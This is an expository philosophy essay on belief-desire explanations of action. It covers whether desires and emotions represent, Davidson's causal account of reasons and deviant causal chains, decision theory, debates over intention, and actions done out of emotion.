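# Belief-desire explanations of action and the question whether desires and emotions represent

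## What it means to ask whether passions represent

A belief-desire explanation accounts for what someone does by citing something she wanted and something she believed. Suppose a woman sees a loose dog on the pavement ahead of her and crosses the road. If a friend asks why, she can answer that the dog scares her, and the friend will easily infer that she wanted to keep away from the dog and believed that crossing would do it. The case contains a belief, a desire, an emotion (fear of the dog) and an action (crossing the road).

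People also use these explanations to predict actions. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party this evening. Anyone who knows this expects him to stay away.

The belief in the dog example clearly represents something, because it presents things as being a certain way. If the dog trots across the road after her, the belief was false. It is harder to say whether the desire and the fear represent anything. David Hume called such states passions. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he held that a passion represents nothing, so it cannot be true, false or contrary to reason. Philosophers still disagree about this, partly because people use the word "represent" for several different features of a mental state.

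### Action, object and content

An intentional action is something an agent does for a reason, under at least one description of what she does. The woman crosses the road to avoid the dog. In crossing, she may also force a cyclist to brake, perhaps without noticing. Her crossing is a single action, intentional under the description "avoiding the dog" but not under the description "forcing a cyclist to brake". A sneeze is not intentional under any description.

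Philosophers also use "intentionality" in a much broader sense, for the way mental states are about things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes intending, a specific state of mind with its own role in producing action, from intentionality, which beliefs, hopes, love and hatred all have. The woman's fear is intentional in this broader sense because it is about the dog, even though she did not intend to be afraid.

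A state's object is what the state is about. If a woman fears a dog, the dog is the object of her fear. The object need not exist, since a child can hate the monster under her bed. Grzankowski's *Non-Propositional Attitudes* discusses a puzzle that the logician A. N. Prior saw in this. Jones's fear of Sally looks like a relation between Jones and Sally if she exists, but it cannot be one if she doesn't. Yet the fear seems to be the same sort of state either way, and either way it will keep Jones out of the room where he thinks she is. Prior's puzzle is a reason not to treat "has an object" as meaning "stands in a relation to some existing thing".

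The content of a state is what someone believes, wants or fears, and a that-clause usually gives it. When Galileo believes that the earth moves, the content of his belief is the proposition that the earth moves. Philosophers call a state with a content of this kind a propositional attitude, and they commonly sort such attitudes into two camps. Cognitive states, such as believing, suspecting and expecting, present things as being some way. Conative states, such as desiring, are the ones that move an agent to change things; the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts wishing and hoping here too. (A common way of drawing the line is by "direction of fit", meaning whether the state should match the world or the world should match the state.)

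A mental state can have an object without having content, though the two are easily confused because some states have both, such as the belief that the earth moves, which is also about the earth. If John loves Bill, Bill is the object of John's love, but it makes little sense to ask when that love would be true, accurate or satisfied. Grzankowski takes content to be whatever makes a state open to that sort of evaluation, so he concludes that loving someone, like fearing snakes or liking the colour red, has an object but no content. He also argues that the difference does not depend on the kind of thing a state is about, using the example of someone whose favourite proposition is that two is prime. Her liking has a proposition as its object but still has no content, since the truth of the proposition does not make things the way she likes them to be. Cottrell (2021), in *Representation and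 Copying in Hume’s Treatise and Later Works*, draws a similar contrast between believing in God, which is directed on an object, and believing that Caesar died in his bed, which has a propositional content.

Many desires seem to have only an object. "I want a sloop" mentions a boat and contains no that-clause. W. V. Quine proposed reading it as "I want that I have a sloop", which supplies a content and also handles the person who wants some sloop or other but no particular one. As Grzankowski points out, many linguists and philosophers of language now resist this rewriting, because later methods in semantics can deal with the short sentence as it stands. So it is an open question whether every desire has a content. The woman's desire pretty clearly does, though, since she wants it to be the case that she is out of the dog's reach.

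Philosophers also dispute what having a content amounts to. In *Propositional Attitudes?*, Merricks (2009) separates fearing dogs from fearing that a dog will bite. He grants that a that-clause can completely express the second fear, but denies that this fear is a relation to a proposition. Propositions are abstract, he argues, and a man who fears that a tiger will attack him is not thereby afraid of anything abstract. He thinks the same holds for desire. Merricks is objecting to a theory about the underlying structure of these states. Even if he is right, we can still say what the man fears will happen, which is all "content" needs to mean here.

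### Three separate questions

With these terms in place, the question whether a desire or an emotion represents breaks up into three:

1. Does it have an object?
2. Does it have a content with a satisfaction condition?
3. Does it represent in the strict sense, so that it can be inaccurate?

A desire's satisfaction condition is how the world must be for the desire to be fulfilled. Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, defends what she calls the standard view, on which a desire that p is satisfied if and only if p obtains. This condition does not mention feelings, so if the dog's owner quietly puts it on a lead, the woman's desire that it not reach her may be satisfied without her knowing. One objection is that the standard view ignores the particular ways in which people want things. For example, a single cold drop would not give a man who wants coffee what he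 wants, although he would then have coffee. Another objection concerns desires that are conditional on their own persistence, as when someone wants ice cream after dinner provided that she still wants it by then. Farokhi Kakesh thinks the standard view can answer both objections.

To represent, in the strict sense, is to present something as being so, and anything that does this can also misrepresent. A state's accuracy condition is how the world must be for the state to be right about its object. Merricks links truth to representation in the same way. On his view, the proposition that a thing has some property represents the thing as having that property, and is true only if it represents things as they are.

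A case from Lauria (2017), in *The 'Guise of the Ought-to-Be'*, shows why having a satisfaction condition does not entail having an accuracy condition. Sam believes that it is sunny in London when it is raining, so his belief is false. If he instead has a desire with the same content, that it be sunny in London, the rain frustrates his desire, but he is not wrong about the weather. His desire might still present something else as so, for example that sunshine would be good, but that needs a separate argument.

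Some philosophers, including John Searle, use "represent" more broadly, so that any state with satisfaction conditions represents. According to a short review of his book in the *Review of Metaphysics*, *Intentionality* (1984), he holds that all directedness on an object goes through a "representative content", which fixes a state's conditions of satisfaction, and he applies this to desires and intentions as well as beliefs. Desires obviously represent in this sense, but someone who says so could agree on every fact about desire with someone who denies that desires represent in the strict sense, and differ only in how they use the word.

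### Four states compared

Ordinary examples give different patterns of answers. The entries below record how each state looks before any theory gets to work on it.

| State | Object | Satisfaction condition | Accuracy condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirst, as a sensation | Apparently none | None | Apparently none |
| A wish for rain | Rain | That it rains | None on its face; disputed |
| Anger at a friend | The friend | None obvious | Disputed; perhaps that the friend did wrong |
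| The belief that it is raining | The weather | That it is raining | That it is raining |

"Thirst" can mean either a feeling or a desire to drink. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on the philosopher Fred Dretske, distinguishes the two. A person may have a standing desire to quench her thirst whenever she is thirsty, and the feeling of thirst then triggers her to act on that desire. The desire has a content, but the dry, nagging feeling does not obviously have one, or even an object. Franz Brentano, who revived the notion of intentionality in the nineteenth century, took aboutness to be the mark of everything mental, so on his view thirst must be about something too. Whether thirst has an object matters for Hume's claim that an angry man's passion refers to other objects no more than his thirst does, or his being over five feet tall.

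A wish for rain has a clear satisfaction condition, which rain tomorrow would meet. But someone who wishes for rain in a drought does not take it to be raining, so the dry sky does not make her wish inaccurate. Some philosophers are reluctant to call her state a desire because she can normally do nothing about the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains that theorists who define desire by dispositions to act may class attitudes to things beyond anyone's control, such as wanting never to have been born, as mere wishes. Whether or not they are called desires, such wishes are still conative and have satisfaction conditions.

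Despite Hume's remark, anger at a friend clearly has an object, but its other features are less clear. If the anger is simply at the friend, no that-clause seems to capture it, and no event would count as its coming true. Aristotle, however, defined anger as partly a desire for revenge, and on that definition it would have a satisfaction condition. Anger can also be about a state of affairs without having a target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) describes someone who is angry that his life has turned out a certain way but is not angry at anybody, including himself. Some low or elated moods seem to have neither a target nor a state of affairs that they are about.

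If the friend did nothing wrong, most people would say that the anger is out of place. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the parallel point that when someone is afraid of a harmless thing, the fear should change. On one reading, emotions have accuracy conditions, with fear presenting its object as dangerous and anger presenting its object as offensive. On another, the only mistake lies in a belief behind the emotion, such as the belief that the friend told a secret. The example alone is not enough to decide between these readings.

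The three questions are hard to tell apart for the belief that it is raining, since the rain settles all three. Lauria stretches "satisfied" to cover beliefs, and in that sense a belief is satisfied exactly when it is accurate. This may be why people who start from belief tend to assume that a state with a content must represent in the strict sense.

### The main answers and what depends on them

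On the view closest to Hume's, passions are motivational states that represent nothing. Whiting still defends this view for emotions in *Emotions as Original Existences*, which treats them as bodily feelings that are not in themselves about anything and offers this as an alternative to the now mainstream view that emotions represent. A more moderate view says that desires have content but do not present anything as being the case. Many philosophers reject both views and hold that desires and emotions represent value. On their account, a desire to swim presents swimming as good (the "guise of the good"), and fear of a dog presents the dog as dangerous.

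In *Introduction*, which opens a collection on the nature of desire, Lauria and Deonna (2017) observe that most philosophers since Hume have assumed that desire is essentially a motivational state. That assumption leaves open whether desires represent. According to a widely held theory described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to desire p is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring p about. This theory defines desire entirely by motivation, yet it gives every desire a content, p.

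The choice among these answers affects whether an ultimate goal, something a person wants for its own sake, can be mistaken. If desires represent value, she can be wrong about what is worth wanting, much as she can be wrong about the dog. If they do not, she can be wrong about the facts and about the means to her goal, but not about the goal itself. The choice also affects what evidence we need before saying that an agent has a goal. Rats, for example, seem to want to get away from cats. If wanting something requires representing it as good, an observer has to show that rats can represent things as good, not just that they run away.

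## Explaining an action by a belief and a desire

Most current work on belief-desire explanation starts from Donald Davidson's paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which appeared in 1963 and opens his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson claims that to understand how a reason explains an action, we have to see, at least roughly, what the agent wanted and believed. He also claims, contrary to what many philosophers of action thought at the time, that this desire and belief caused the action.

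### The primary reason

Davidson calls the pair a "primary reason". It consists of a pro attitude toward actions of a certain kind and a belief that one's own action is of that kind. The woman who crossed the road had a pro attitude toward actions that would keep her away from the dog, and she believed that crossing was one of them. In conversation, people usually mention only one of the two. If a man says he is biting his thumb at you because he wants to insult you, he need not add that he believes thumb-biting will insult you.

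Davidson uses "pro attitude" broadly, to include wants and urges, moral views, aesthetic principles, economic prejudices and social conventions, so long as they favour actions of some kind. A pro attitude can last a lifetime, like a love of children, or be a passing fancy to touch someone's elbow. In one of his examples, James goes to church to please his mother, and his pro attitude may be that he enjoys pleasing her or merely that he thinks it his duty. Because the category is so broad, it is hard to find an intentional action done without a pro attitude, but we also learn little from the theory about what pro attitudes have in common.

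Davidson says that a pro attitude need not be a judgment that the action is worth doing. A man might have a yen all his life to drink a can of paint, and finally give in to it, without ever thinking it worth doing. But Davidson also holds that whenever someone acts for a reason, there is, from her point of view, something to be said for the action. These remarks are compatible if the "something" is only a feature that attracts her. The 1963 paper does not settle whether being attracted to a feature already involves seeing it as good.

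Emotions also explain actions through a belief and a desire. A man's claustrophobia explains why he left a cocktail party, Davidson says, because we know that people want to get away from what they fear. This kind of explanation works whether or not the fear itself represents anything.

A person's reason may explain her action under one description but not under another. In Davidson's best-known example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. These are four descriptions of a single action. The man's desire to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler. Davidson therefore includes descriptions in his necessary condition, C1. Something is a primary reason for an action A, under a description d, only if it consists of a pro attitude toward actions that have some property and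 a belief that A, described as d, has this property.

C1 requires a pro attitude toward a kind of action, not toward one particular event. The man turned on the light at an exact moment and in an exact way, but many other actions would also have satisfied his desire. This matters because, as Hunter (2015) explains in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, a desire about one particular event could not exist until the event did, so it could not be among the event's causes. Hunter thinks Davidson should have made the same distinction for beliefs. Before she acts, someone can believe that flipping the switch will light the room. While she acts, she can also believe that this particular movement is lighting the room. Only the earlier belief could help cause the action; the later one is her awareness of what she is doing.

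### Why Davidson thought that reasons are causes

Candlish and Damnjanovic (2010) report in *Reasons, actions, and the will* that many of Davidson's contemporaries were convinced that a reason could not cause anything. On this view, "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" does not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Glock (2014) traces this consensus in *Reasons for Action* to Gilbert Ryle and the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose followers put it forward in a series of short books in the 1950s and early 1960s.

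They had a different account of what a reason does. A. I. Melden, one of these followers, described a driver who raises his arm. When we learn that he is signalling a turn, we understand what he is doing because we can connect the movement with the rules of the road and the junction ahead. On this view, giving a reason redescribes the action so that its point becomes clear, and we don't need to look for an earlier event inside the driver that caused his arm to rise.

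Davidson agreed that reasons redescribe actions, but he thought that redescription leaves something out. Suppose a man exercises, wants to lose weight and believes that exercise will help. All of this could be true while he exercises only to impress a neighbour, so he can have a reason to exercise without exercising for that reason. Davidson distinguishes "he exercised *and* he wanted to lose weight" from "he exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight" by claiming, in what he labels C2, that in the second case the primary reason caused the action. In another of his examples, you poison Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. Each desire makes sense of the poisoning, and you may be wrong about which one made you do it.

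This argument is a challenge to supply an alternative to C2. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, observes that the main support for C2 is the lack of any real alternative. Glock lists two that Wittgenstein's work has inspired. On the first, the operative reason is the one that fits the pattern of the agent's thoughts, words and deeds. On the second, it is the reason the agent weighed in deliberation, before or after acting. Glock does not decide whether either succeeds, and the poisoning case looks hard for both. The poisoner's two wants might fit the pattern of his life equally well, and if he deceives himself, he might have weighed only the more flattering one.

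### The objections to causes

Melden's most influential objection was that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect. He argued that something counts as a motive for raising one's arm because of its connection with raising one's arm. He concluded that this connection is logical, so the motive cannot be a cause.

Davidson had two main replies. First, he argued that a reason and the action it explains are different things, since someone can want to turn on a light and never do so. Describing an action by its reason doesn't make them the same thing, just as calling an injury a burn doesn't make it the same thing as its cause. Second, he argued that logical relations hold between descriptions, while causal relations hold between events however we describe them. If A caused B, we can call A "the cause of B", and it is then trivially true that the cause of B caused B, but A still caused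 B.

A weaker version of the objection survives these replies. G. E. M. Anscombe, a student of Wittgenstein's, wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". If someone never tries to get a thing even when it would be easy, that counts against saying that he wants it, and Glock takes this to be part of what "want" means. Davidson could accept this. He compares desires with solubility. Even if "soluble" just means "would dissolve in water", we still learn something when we hear that a lump dissolved because it was soluble. Desires are less closely tied to any single test, since they also show in feelings and in other actions. Glock seems right to conclude that the link in meaning marks a difference in how we talk about reasons, and to leave open that reasons are causes.

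Other critics argued that causation requires general laws, but no law predicts what a person with a given desire will do. Davidson replied that he could be certain a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. In his view, a causal claim implies only that some law covers the two events under some description, which might be neurological. For example, if a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, the law that covers them need not mention the pages on which they were reported.

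Davidson also considered the worry that beliefs and desires are lasting states, while causes are events. He answered that we do sometimes cite states as causes, as when a bridge collapses because of a structural defect, and that there is usually an event as well, such as a driver noticing that his turn is coming up. Glock argues that this changes the doctrine, because the cause is now strictly the onset of a belief or desire, and the lasting state is only a condition that helps to explain the effect. This is a fair correction, but the explanation is still causal.

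By the account of Lepore and Ludwig, in *Davidson*, his view quickly became orthodoxy.

### Deviant causal chains

Davidson said in a footnote to the 1963 paper that C1 and C2 were not jointly sufficient for acting for a reason. "Freedom to Act" (1973) shows why with the case of a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of them. The thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens. His belief and desire would make sense of letting go, and they caused him to let go, but he did not do it intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

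Keil explains in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* that such chains can go wrong at different stages. The climber's chain goes wrong between his mental state and the movement of his hand, so he performs no action. In a case that Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man tries to shoot someone and misses widely, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The shooting was intentional, and the chain went wrong only afterwards.

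David Armstrong handled the case of the pigs by requiring that the result come about roughly as the agent had reasoned it would. The gunman expected a bullet, not the pigs, to kill his victim. Keil replies that nothing happens exactly as planned. No gunman plans the precise path of a bullet, so some departures from the plan must be allowed, and Armstrong's requirement gives no way to tell which. It also doesn't resolve the case of the climber, who may have had no plan about how his hand would open.

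Other proposals address the climber case. Myles Brand required the bodily process to start immediately after its mental cause, so that a fit of nerves could not come between them. Keil objects that this rule would also exclude many ordinary intentional actions. John Searle required the intention to stay effective throughout the action. But a gunman can do nothing more once the bullet has left the gun. And if "effective" means that the agent stays in control, the theory relies on the notion of agency it was supposed to explain.

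Alvin Goldman thought that philosophers could leave it to neurophysiologists to describe the normal route from wants to movements. Keil doubts that this could work in general, because the distinction between normal and deviant causal chains is not found in nature. Someone must first draw it by asking which results the agent brought about intentionally, and the deviant cases may have nothing physiological in common. He allows that the approach might work for cases like the climber's, where something may go wrong in the control of the muscles.

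Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop instead require the movement to depend on the content of the intention, so that if the agent had intended a slightly different movement, she would have moved in a correspondingly different way. A hand that opens from nerves fails this test, since it would presumably have opened in the same way whatever the climber intended. Keil objects that the test appeals to more than causal relations between single events, which are all that Davidson's theory allows. This matters only if we want to keep that part of Davidson's theory, so the proposal still looks like the most promising one for the climber, though it needs a supplement for the pigs. McDonnell, in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, argues that the fault is in the causal relation itself. He claims that three well-known deviant chains all violate Stephen Yablo's requirement that a cause be proportional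 to its effect, which means roughly that the cause should include enough to bring about the effect and not much more.

Hunter raises a different puzzle. The climber does not know that he is letting go in the way that people normally know what they are doing. On Hunter's reading, Davidson thought that intentional action requires such knowledge, so he could have dismissed the case on that ground, but he never did.

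Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action, because a complete account would amount to a law that whenever certain beliefs and desires are present under certain conditions, a certain type of intentional action follows. He thought that no such strict law could exist in the vocabulary of belief and desire. Speaks asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as that of his opponents. To some extent it does, since he cannot define acting for a reason. But he can still say what is missing when a man wants to lose weight and exercises only to impress a neighbour, which his opponents have more trouble doing. Everyday explanations do not need the definition, since we can usually tell whether a man let go of a rope or lost his grip.

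### Whether reasons are facts

A more recent objection is that reasons are not mental states, even though actions have causes. Alvarez (2016), in *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality*, defends "Factualism", the view that all reasons are facts. If someone asks the woman why she crossed the road, she can say that there was a loose dog, which is a fact about the dog rather than about her own mind.

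The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses Othello to illustrate an objection to the view that the reasons people act on are mental states. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful, but when he deliberates, he thinks about her supposed infidelity and not about his belief. Jonathan Dancy adds that it must be possible to act for a good reason. For example, the fact that a sugar tax would reduce child obesity is a reason to introduce one, and a finance minister can introduce it for that reason. If the minister's reason had to be a state of her mind, it could never be the same as the reason in favour of the tax. Arguments like these have made the mental-state view a minority position.

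Othello is a problem for factualism, though, because Desdemona was faithful, so the supposed fact of her infidelity does not exist. Alvarez answers that someone in his position acts on a merely apparent reason. Other philosophers say that his reason was a false proposition, which commits them to odd sentences such as "His reason for hurrying was that the shop was about to close, although it wasn't."

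The best reply for a defender of causes is to separate the consideration a person acts on from what explains her acting on it. The defender can draw on Davidson, who says in his 1963 paper that your stepping on my toes does not explain why I step on yours unless I believe that you did it, and that my belief explains my action whether it is true or false. Similarly, Othello's belief explains the killing even though Desdemona was innocent. The defender loses little by letting the factualist have the word "reason", since he can still hold that the agent's believing and wanting cause what she does. The dispute does, however, show a difference between belief and desire. What Othello believes is a consideration he can act on, while his desire for revenge helps to move him without being such a consideration, at least in the encyclopedia's usage.

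### Weighing several desires at once

A primary reason gives one consideration in favor of an action. People usually have several desires, some of which conflict, and they are often unsure what will happen. Davidson saw that predicting actions requires some way to compare the force of different beliefs and desires. He had worked on this problem in the 1950s with Patrick Suppes and others in decision theory, the formal study of choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the theory is as much about beliefs and desires as about choice.

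In decision theory both states come in degrees. Let C(w given a) be how confident the agent is that outcome w will come about if she does a, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let V(w) be a number for how much she wants w. The value of the act is then

V(a) = Σ C(w given a) × V(w),

where Σ means adding up the products for all the possible outcomes. The agent should choose the act with the highest value.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. For her, carrying it has a value of −1 and getting wet has a value of −10, and she thinks the chance of rain is 0.4.

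| Act | Rain (0.4) | No rain (0.6) | Value of the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | −1 | −1 | 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × (−1) = −1 |
| Leave it at home | −10 | 0 | 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 0 = −4 |

So she should carry it. A change in either her beliefs or her desires could reverse this. If she came to think the chance of rain was below 0.1, leaving the umbrella would score better than −1. If the chance stayed at 0.4 but she minded getting wet much less, scoring it at −2, leaving the umbrella would score −0.8, which is also better than −1.

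In this example it does not matter how we read "given a", because taking an umbrella neither causes rain nor is a sign of it, but in other cases it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a puzzle in which you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. Before you choose, a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Evidential decision theorists recommend taking only the closed box, because doing so is good evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theorists recommend taking both, because your choice cannot change what is already in the closed box.

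The formula makes some substantial assumptions about desire. One is that the sizes of the differences between outcomes matter, not just their order. Whether getting wet scores −10 or −2, the woman likes being dry without an umbrella best and being wet least, yet she should choose differently in the two cases. The zero point and the unit, however, are arbitrary. If we double every number and add 20, carrying the umbrella scores 18 and leaving it scores 12, so carrying it is still better.

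The formula also puts everything the agent cares about, including duty, comfort and fear, on a single scale, with one number for each outcome. It may be doubtful that anyone has such numbers for life as an ascetic monk and life as a happy libertine. Davidson also points out that a person may have one reason to prefer A to B and another to prefer B to A. The numbers represent her preference once it is settled, but not the conflict behind it or how she resolved it.

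A third assumption concerns what counts as an outcome. Davidson reports an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between $400 for certain and an even chance of $1,000. Almost everyone took the $400, but most of the same people preferred a one-in-ten chance of $1,000 to a one-in-five chance of $400. If getting nothing has value 0, the first choice means that V($400) is greater than 0.5 × V($1,000). The second means that 0.1 × V($1,000) is greater than 0.2 × V($400), and multiplying both sides by 5 gives the opposite of the first result. No assignment of values to the sums of money fits both choices. Tversky noted, however, that getting nothing after turning down a certain $400 may be a worse outcome than just getting nothing. If so, the choices can be consistent. Anyone who applies the formula therefore needs to know how the agent sees the outcomes, which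 a list of prizes may not show.

Theorists disagree about what the utility numbers in the formula measure. The utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill took utility to be pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists now take it to measure preference, while John Broome takes it to measure how good an outcome really is. So the −10 for getting wet might measure how strongly the woman would rather stay dry or how bad getting wet would be for her, and the calculation would be the same either way.

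## Actions that a belief and a desire may not explain

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Davidson later realized that his own account could not easily accommodate intentions for the future. Someone may intend to write a book review before she has opened the book. There is no action yet for a belief and a desire to explain, but she seems to have gone further than wanting to write it. Critics have also challenged the account with acts done out of emotion and cases of weakness of will.

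### Plans

Michael Bratman thinks that an intention is a distinct state of mind, neither a desire nor a belief nor a combination of the two. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), he starts from the observation that people make plans. They decide in advance what they will do, sometimes by picking one of several options that attract them equally, and then fit their other arrangements around the choice.

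Bratman argues that, because of this role, intentions must be consistent with one another and with the agent's beliefs in a way that desires need not be. A man can want to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both, without being irrational. If he *intends* to do both, knowing the same thing, he is irrational. Intentions help us to coordinate what we do, and they can't do this well unless we could carry them all out in the world as we believe it to be. Bratman calls this requirement "strong consistency". It does not require the agent to expect success. A cyclist may plan to stop at a bookshop on his way home without believing that he will, because he knows how absent-minded he is. He would be at fault only if he planned to stop while believing something that ruled it out.

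In Bratman's best-known example, an ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, using each hand to guide a missile toward a different target. The games are hard, and he doubts that he will hit either target. He gets a reward for hitting either one, but he knows that the games are linked and will shut down if he is about to hit both. Suppose each attempt would succeed 20 percent of the time, independently of the other. If he plays only one game, he wins 20 percent of the time. If he plays both, he wins whenever exactly one attempt succeeds, which is 32 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32). So it is reasonable for him to try for both.

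Suppose he hits target 1, through skill and in just the way he was trying to. Bratman says he hit it intentionally. If this means he intended to hit target 1, he must also have intended to hit target 2, since he was trying equally hard for each. He would have had two intentions that he knew could not both succeed, which would make him irrational. But he isn't irrational, so Bratman concludes that he intended to hit neither target, though he may have intended to *try* for each.

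Bratman uses this example against the view that doing something intentionally requires intending to do that very thing. In the same paper, he describes his case against the belief-desire model as only indirect. Still, the example is awkward for anyone who identifies an intention with a desire and a belief, because the player wants to hit each target and believes that aiming at it will help.

Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends this identification. On his account, a person intends that something happen if she meets three conditions:

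1. She desires that it happen.
2. She believes that a certain situation will arise, and that behaving in a certain way in that situation would make the desired thing more likely.
3. If she came to believe that the situation had arisen, this desire and belief would move her to start behaving in that way, without any more reasoning.

How strongly a belief and a desire move an agent depends on the strength of the desire multiplied by how much she believes the action would raise the probability of what she desires, much as in decision theory. A basketball player who shoots from beyond halfway as time runs out therefore intends to score, even though he knows that he will probably miss. Sinhababu limits this account to human beings and grants that artificial intelligences built along Bratman's lines could have intentions of a different kind.

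The third condition is the weakest part of the definition. *Intentions in tension* (Tolvanen 2019) defends the account against several older objections but criticizes its reliance on what the agent would do if her beliefs changed. For example, a woman might intend all morning to give a toast, but lose her nerve and any desire to speak when she sees that her turn has come. She fails the third condition, though she did intend to give the toast. Sinhababu admits that he does not know how to reword the condition to avoid such problems.

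In a 1987 book, Bratman listed several ways in which intending to do something differs from strongly desiring to do it. Someone who wants very much to go to the library at noon might still be wondering whether to go to a concert instead. If they *intend* to go, they treat the question as settled and do not reopen it without new information. They also start to work out the details, such as which bus to take.

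Sinhababu replies to each point. A strong desire may leave the question open, but his definition also requires that the desire and belief be ready to produce action without further reasoning. He thinks the fact that people seldom reconsider their intentions needs no special explanation, because they also seldom reconsider their beliefs until something disturbs them. People work out the details because a desire directs their attention to whatever might satisfy it, including buses. And they don't make conflicting plans because they usually expect to do what they intend. If Mike believes at 8 a.m. that a strange new intention will take him to the library at noon, he won't seriously consider other plans for noon, even if he has no wish to go there now.

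Sinhababu can also use this last reply to answer the video game example. His definition implies that the player intends to hit each target, but the player doesn't expect to hit either one, so neither intention gives him a reason to drop the other. The cyclist is a harder case, and Bratman's theory handles it better. The cyclist doesn't expect to stop at the bookshop, but his plans would be faulty if he also arranged to be home too early to stop there. Sinhababu could say that a weak expectation rules out conflicting plans only weakly. That may be how forgetful people behave, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the arrangement, and Sinhababu says he is not giving an account of rational action.

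Bratman also better explains choices between equally attractive options. Sinhababu describes a woman who changes her mind several times between vodka and tequila on her way to the bar, because her desires are about equally strong and keep fluctuating. This does happen, but someone who has picked one of two equally good routes to work usually sticks to it. Sinhababu can, however, explain why some intentions last longer than others. A hungry man who intends to eat three pies in a contest may reconsider after the first because his desire has weakened, even though he has learned nothing new.

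### Acts done out of emotion

In her paper "Arational Actions" (1991), Rosalind Hursthouse described intentional actions that seem to have no purpose. In one of her examples, Jane, who hates Joan, gouges holes in a photograph of her. In others, people kick doors in anger, jump up and down for joy, or cover their faces in the dark out of shame, and a grieving man rolls in his dead wife's clothes.

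Scarantino and Nielsen (2015), in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, explain that Hursthouse attributes three features to most such acts: they are intentional, the agent does not do them for a reason, and she would not have done them if she had not been in the grip of an emotion. Hursthouse accepts that Jane *wanted* to gouge the photograph but denies that Jane believed this would achieve anything. She also rejects the suggestions that Jane was trying to express her hatred or to get some pleasure. Scarantino and Nielsen agree, since people often do such things with neither aim. By contrast, Hursthouse thinks a belief and a desire can explain why someone runs from a bull in fear, because he wants to survive and believes that running will help.

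Adrian Piper's case of a person who scatters money out of elation raises the same problem. A purpose is even harder to find here, because the money would have helped the person achieve almost any purpose they had.

Michael Smith replied in 1998 that we can always find a belief and a desire. The widower wants to roll around in his wife's clothes and believes he can do so just by doing what he is doing. The elated person wants to scatter money and believes that throwing it in the air is a way of scattering it. Davidson's condition C1 requires only such a pair. Hursthouse's examples therefore count against the claim that every intentional action is a means to some further end, but not against C1.

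The harder question is whether the desire Smith supplies explains the act or only restates that it was done. Smith himself says the explanation is "distinctly unsatisfying" until we add the emotion, which disposes people to have such desires. Bennett (2016), in *Expressive Actions*, objects that the explanation only makes us ask why anyone would want to do such a thing.

That seems right, but the desire still explains why Jane's movements take the course they do. If she wants to gouge holes in Joan's photograph, we can predict that she will fetch scissors if her nails are too blunt, leave other people's photographs alone, and be frustrated if someone takes this one away. None of this would follow if her hand had merely twitched. But to explain why she has this desire, we need to know about her hatred.

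Peter Goldie doubted that hatred makes sense of a desire about a photograph. As Scarantino and Nielsen describe his view, the desire that hatred makes immediately intelligible is to scratch out Joan's own eyes. Jane is too civilized to do that, so she only wishes for it, which for Goldie means that she desires it and imagines the desire satisfied, and she then acts on the picture instead. But Jane could imagine the attack and do nothing, so Goldie still seems to need the desire that Smith supplied. His explanation also doesn't cover someone who kicks a table in anger, because the table doesn't stand for anybody. Sabine Döring pointed out that Goldie admits this kick is intentional but gives no belief-desire explanation of it.

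Döring proposed that the feeling in an emotion can move us to act by itself, without a desire. She argued that a desire concerns how the world is to be changed, but that no change to the world could suit a woman's grief at her mother's death, so grief may give her no goal. Scarantino and Nielsen reject the details of Döring's account but agree that emotions can cause actions directly. They compare some of Hursthouse's cases to what animals do when something thwarts their motives.

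Sinhababu (2018), in *Précis of Humean Nature*, answers Döring by treating anger as including a desire to act violently. Kicking a table is a way of acting violently, rather than a means to it. This improves on Smith's reply, because the same desire would also explain why an angry man punches a wall or smashes a plate. Grief is harder to explain this way. The obvious candidate is a desire to be with the dead woman, but the widower knows that rolling in her clothes will not reunite them.

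Bennett has a suggestion that fits grief better. When he and his brothers were deciding whether to carry their grandfather's coffin, their possible reasons for doing so included custom and their mother's unspoken wishes, but he thinks one important reason was that it would do justice to their loss. People can act for such a reason without using the act as a means to anything else. If Bennett is right, the widower wants to do justice to his loss and believes that what he is doing does so. This explanation is much more informative than saying that he wants to roll in some clothes. Bennett does not claim that it covers everything people do out of emotion, and it suits a decision about a funeral better than it suits kicking a door.

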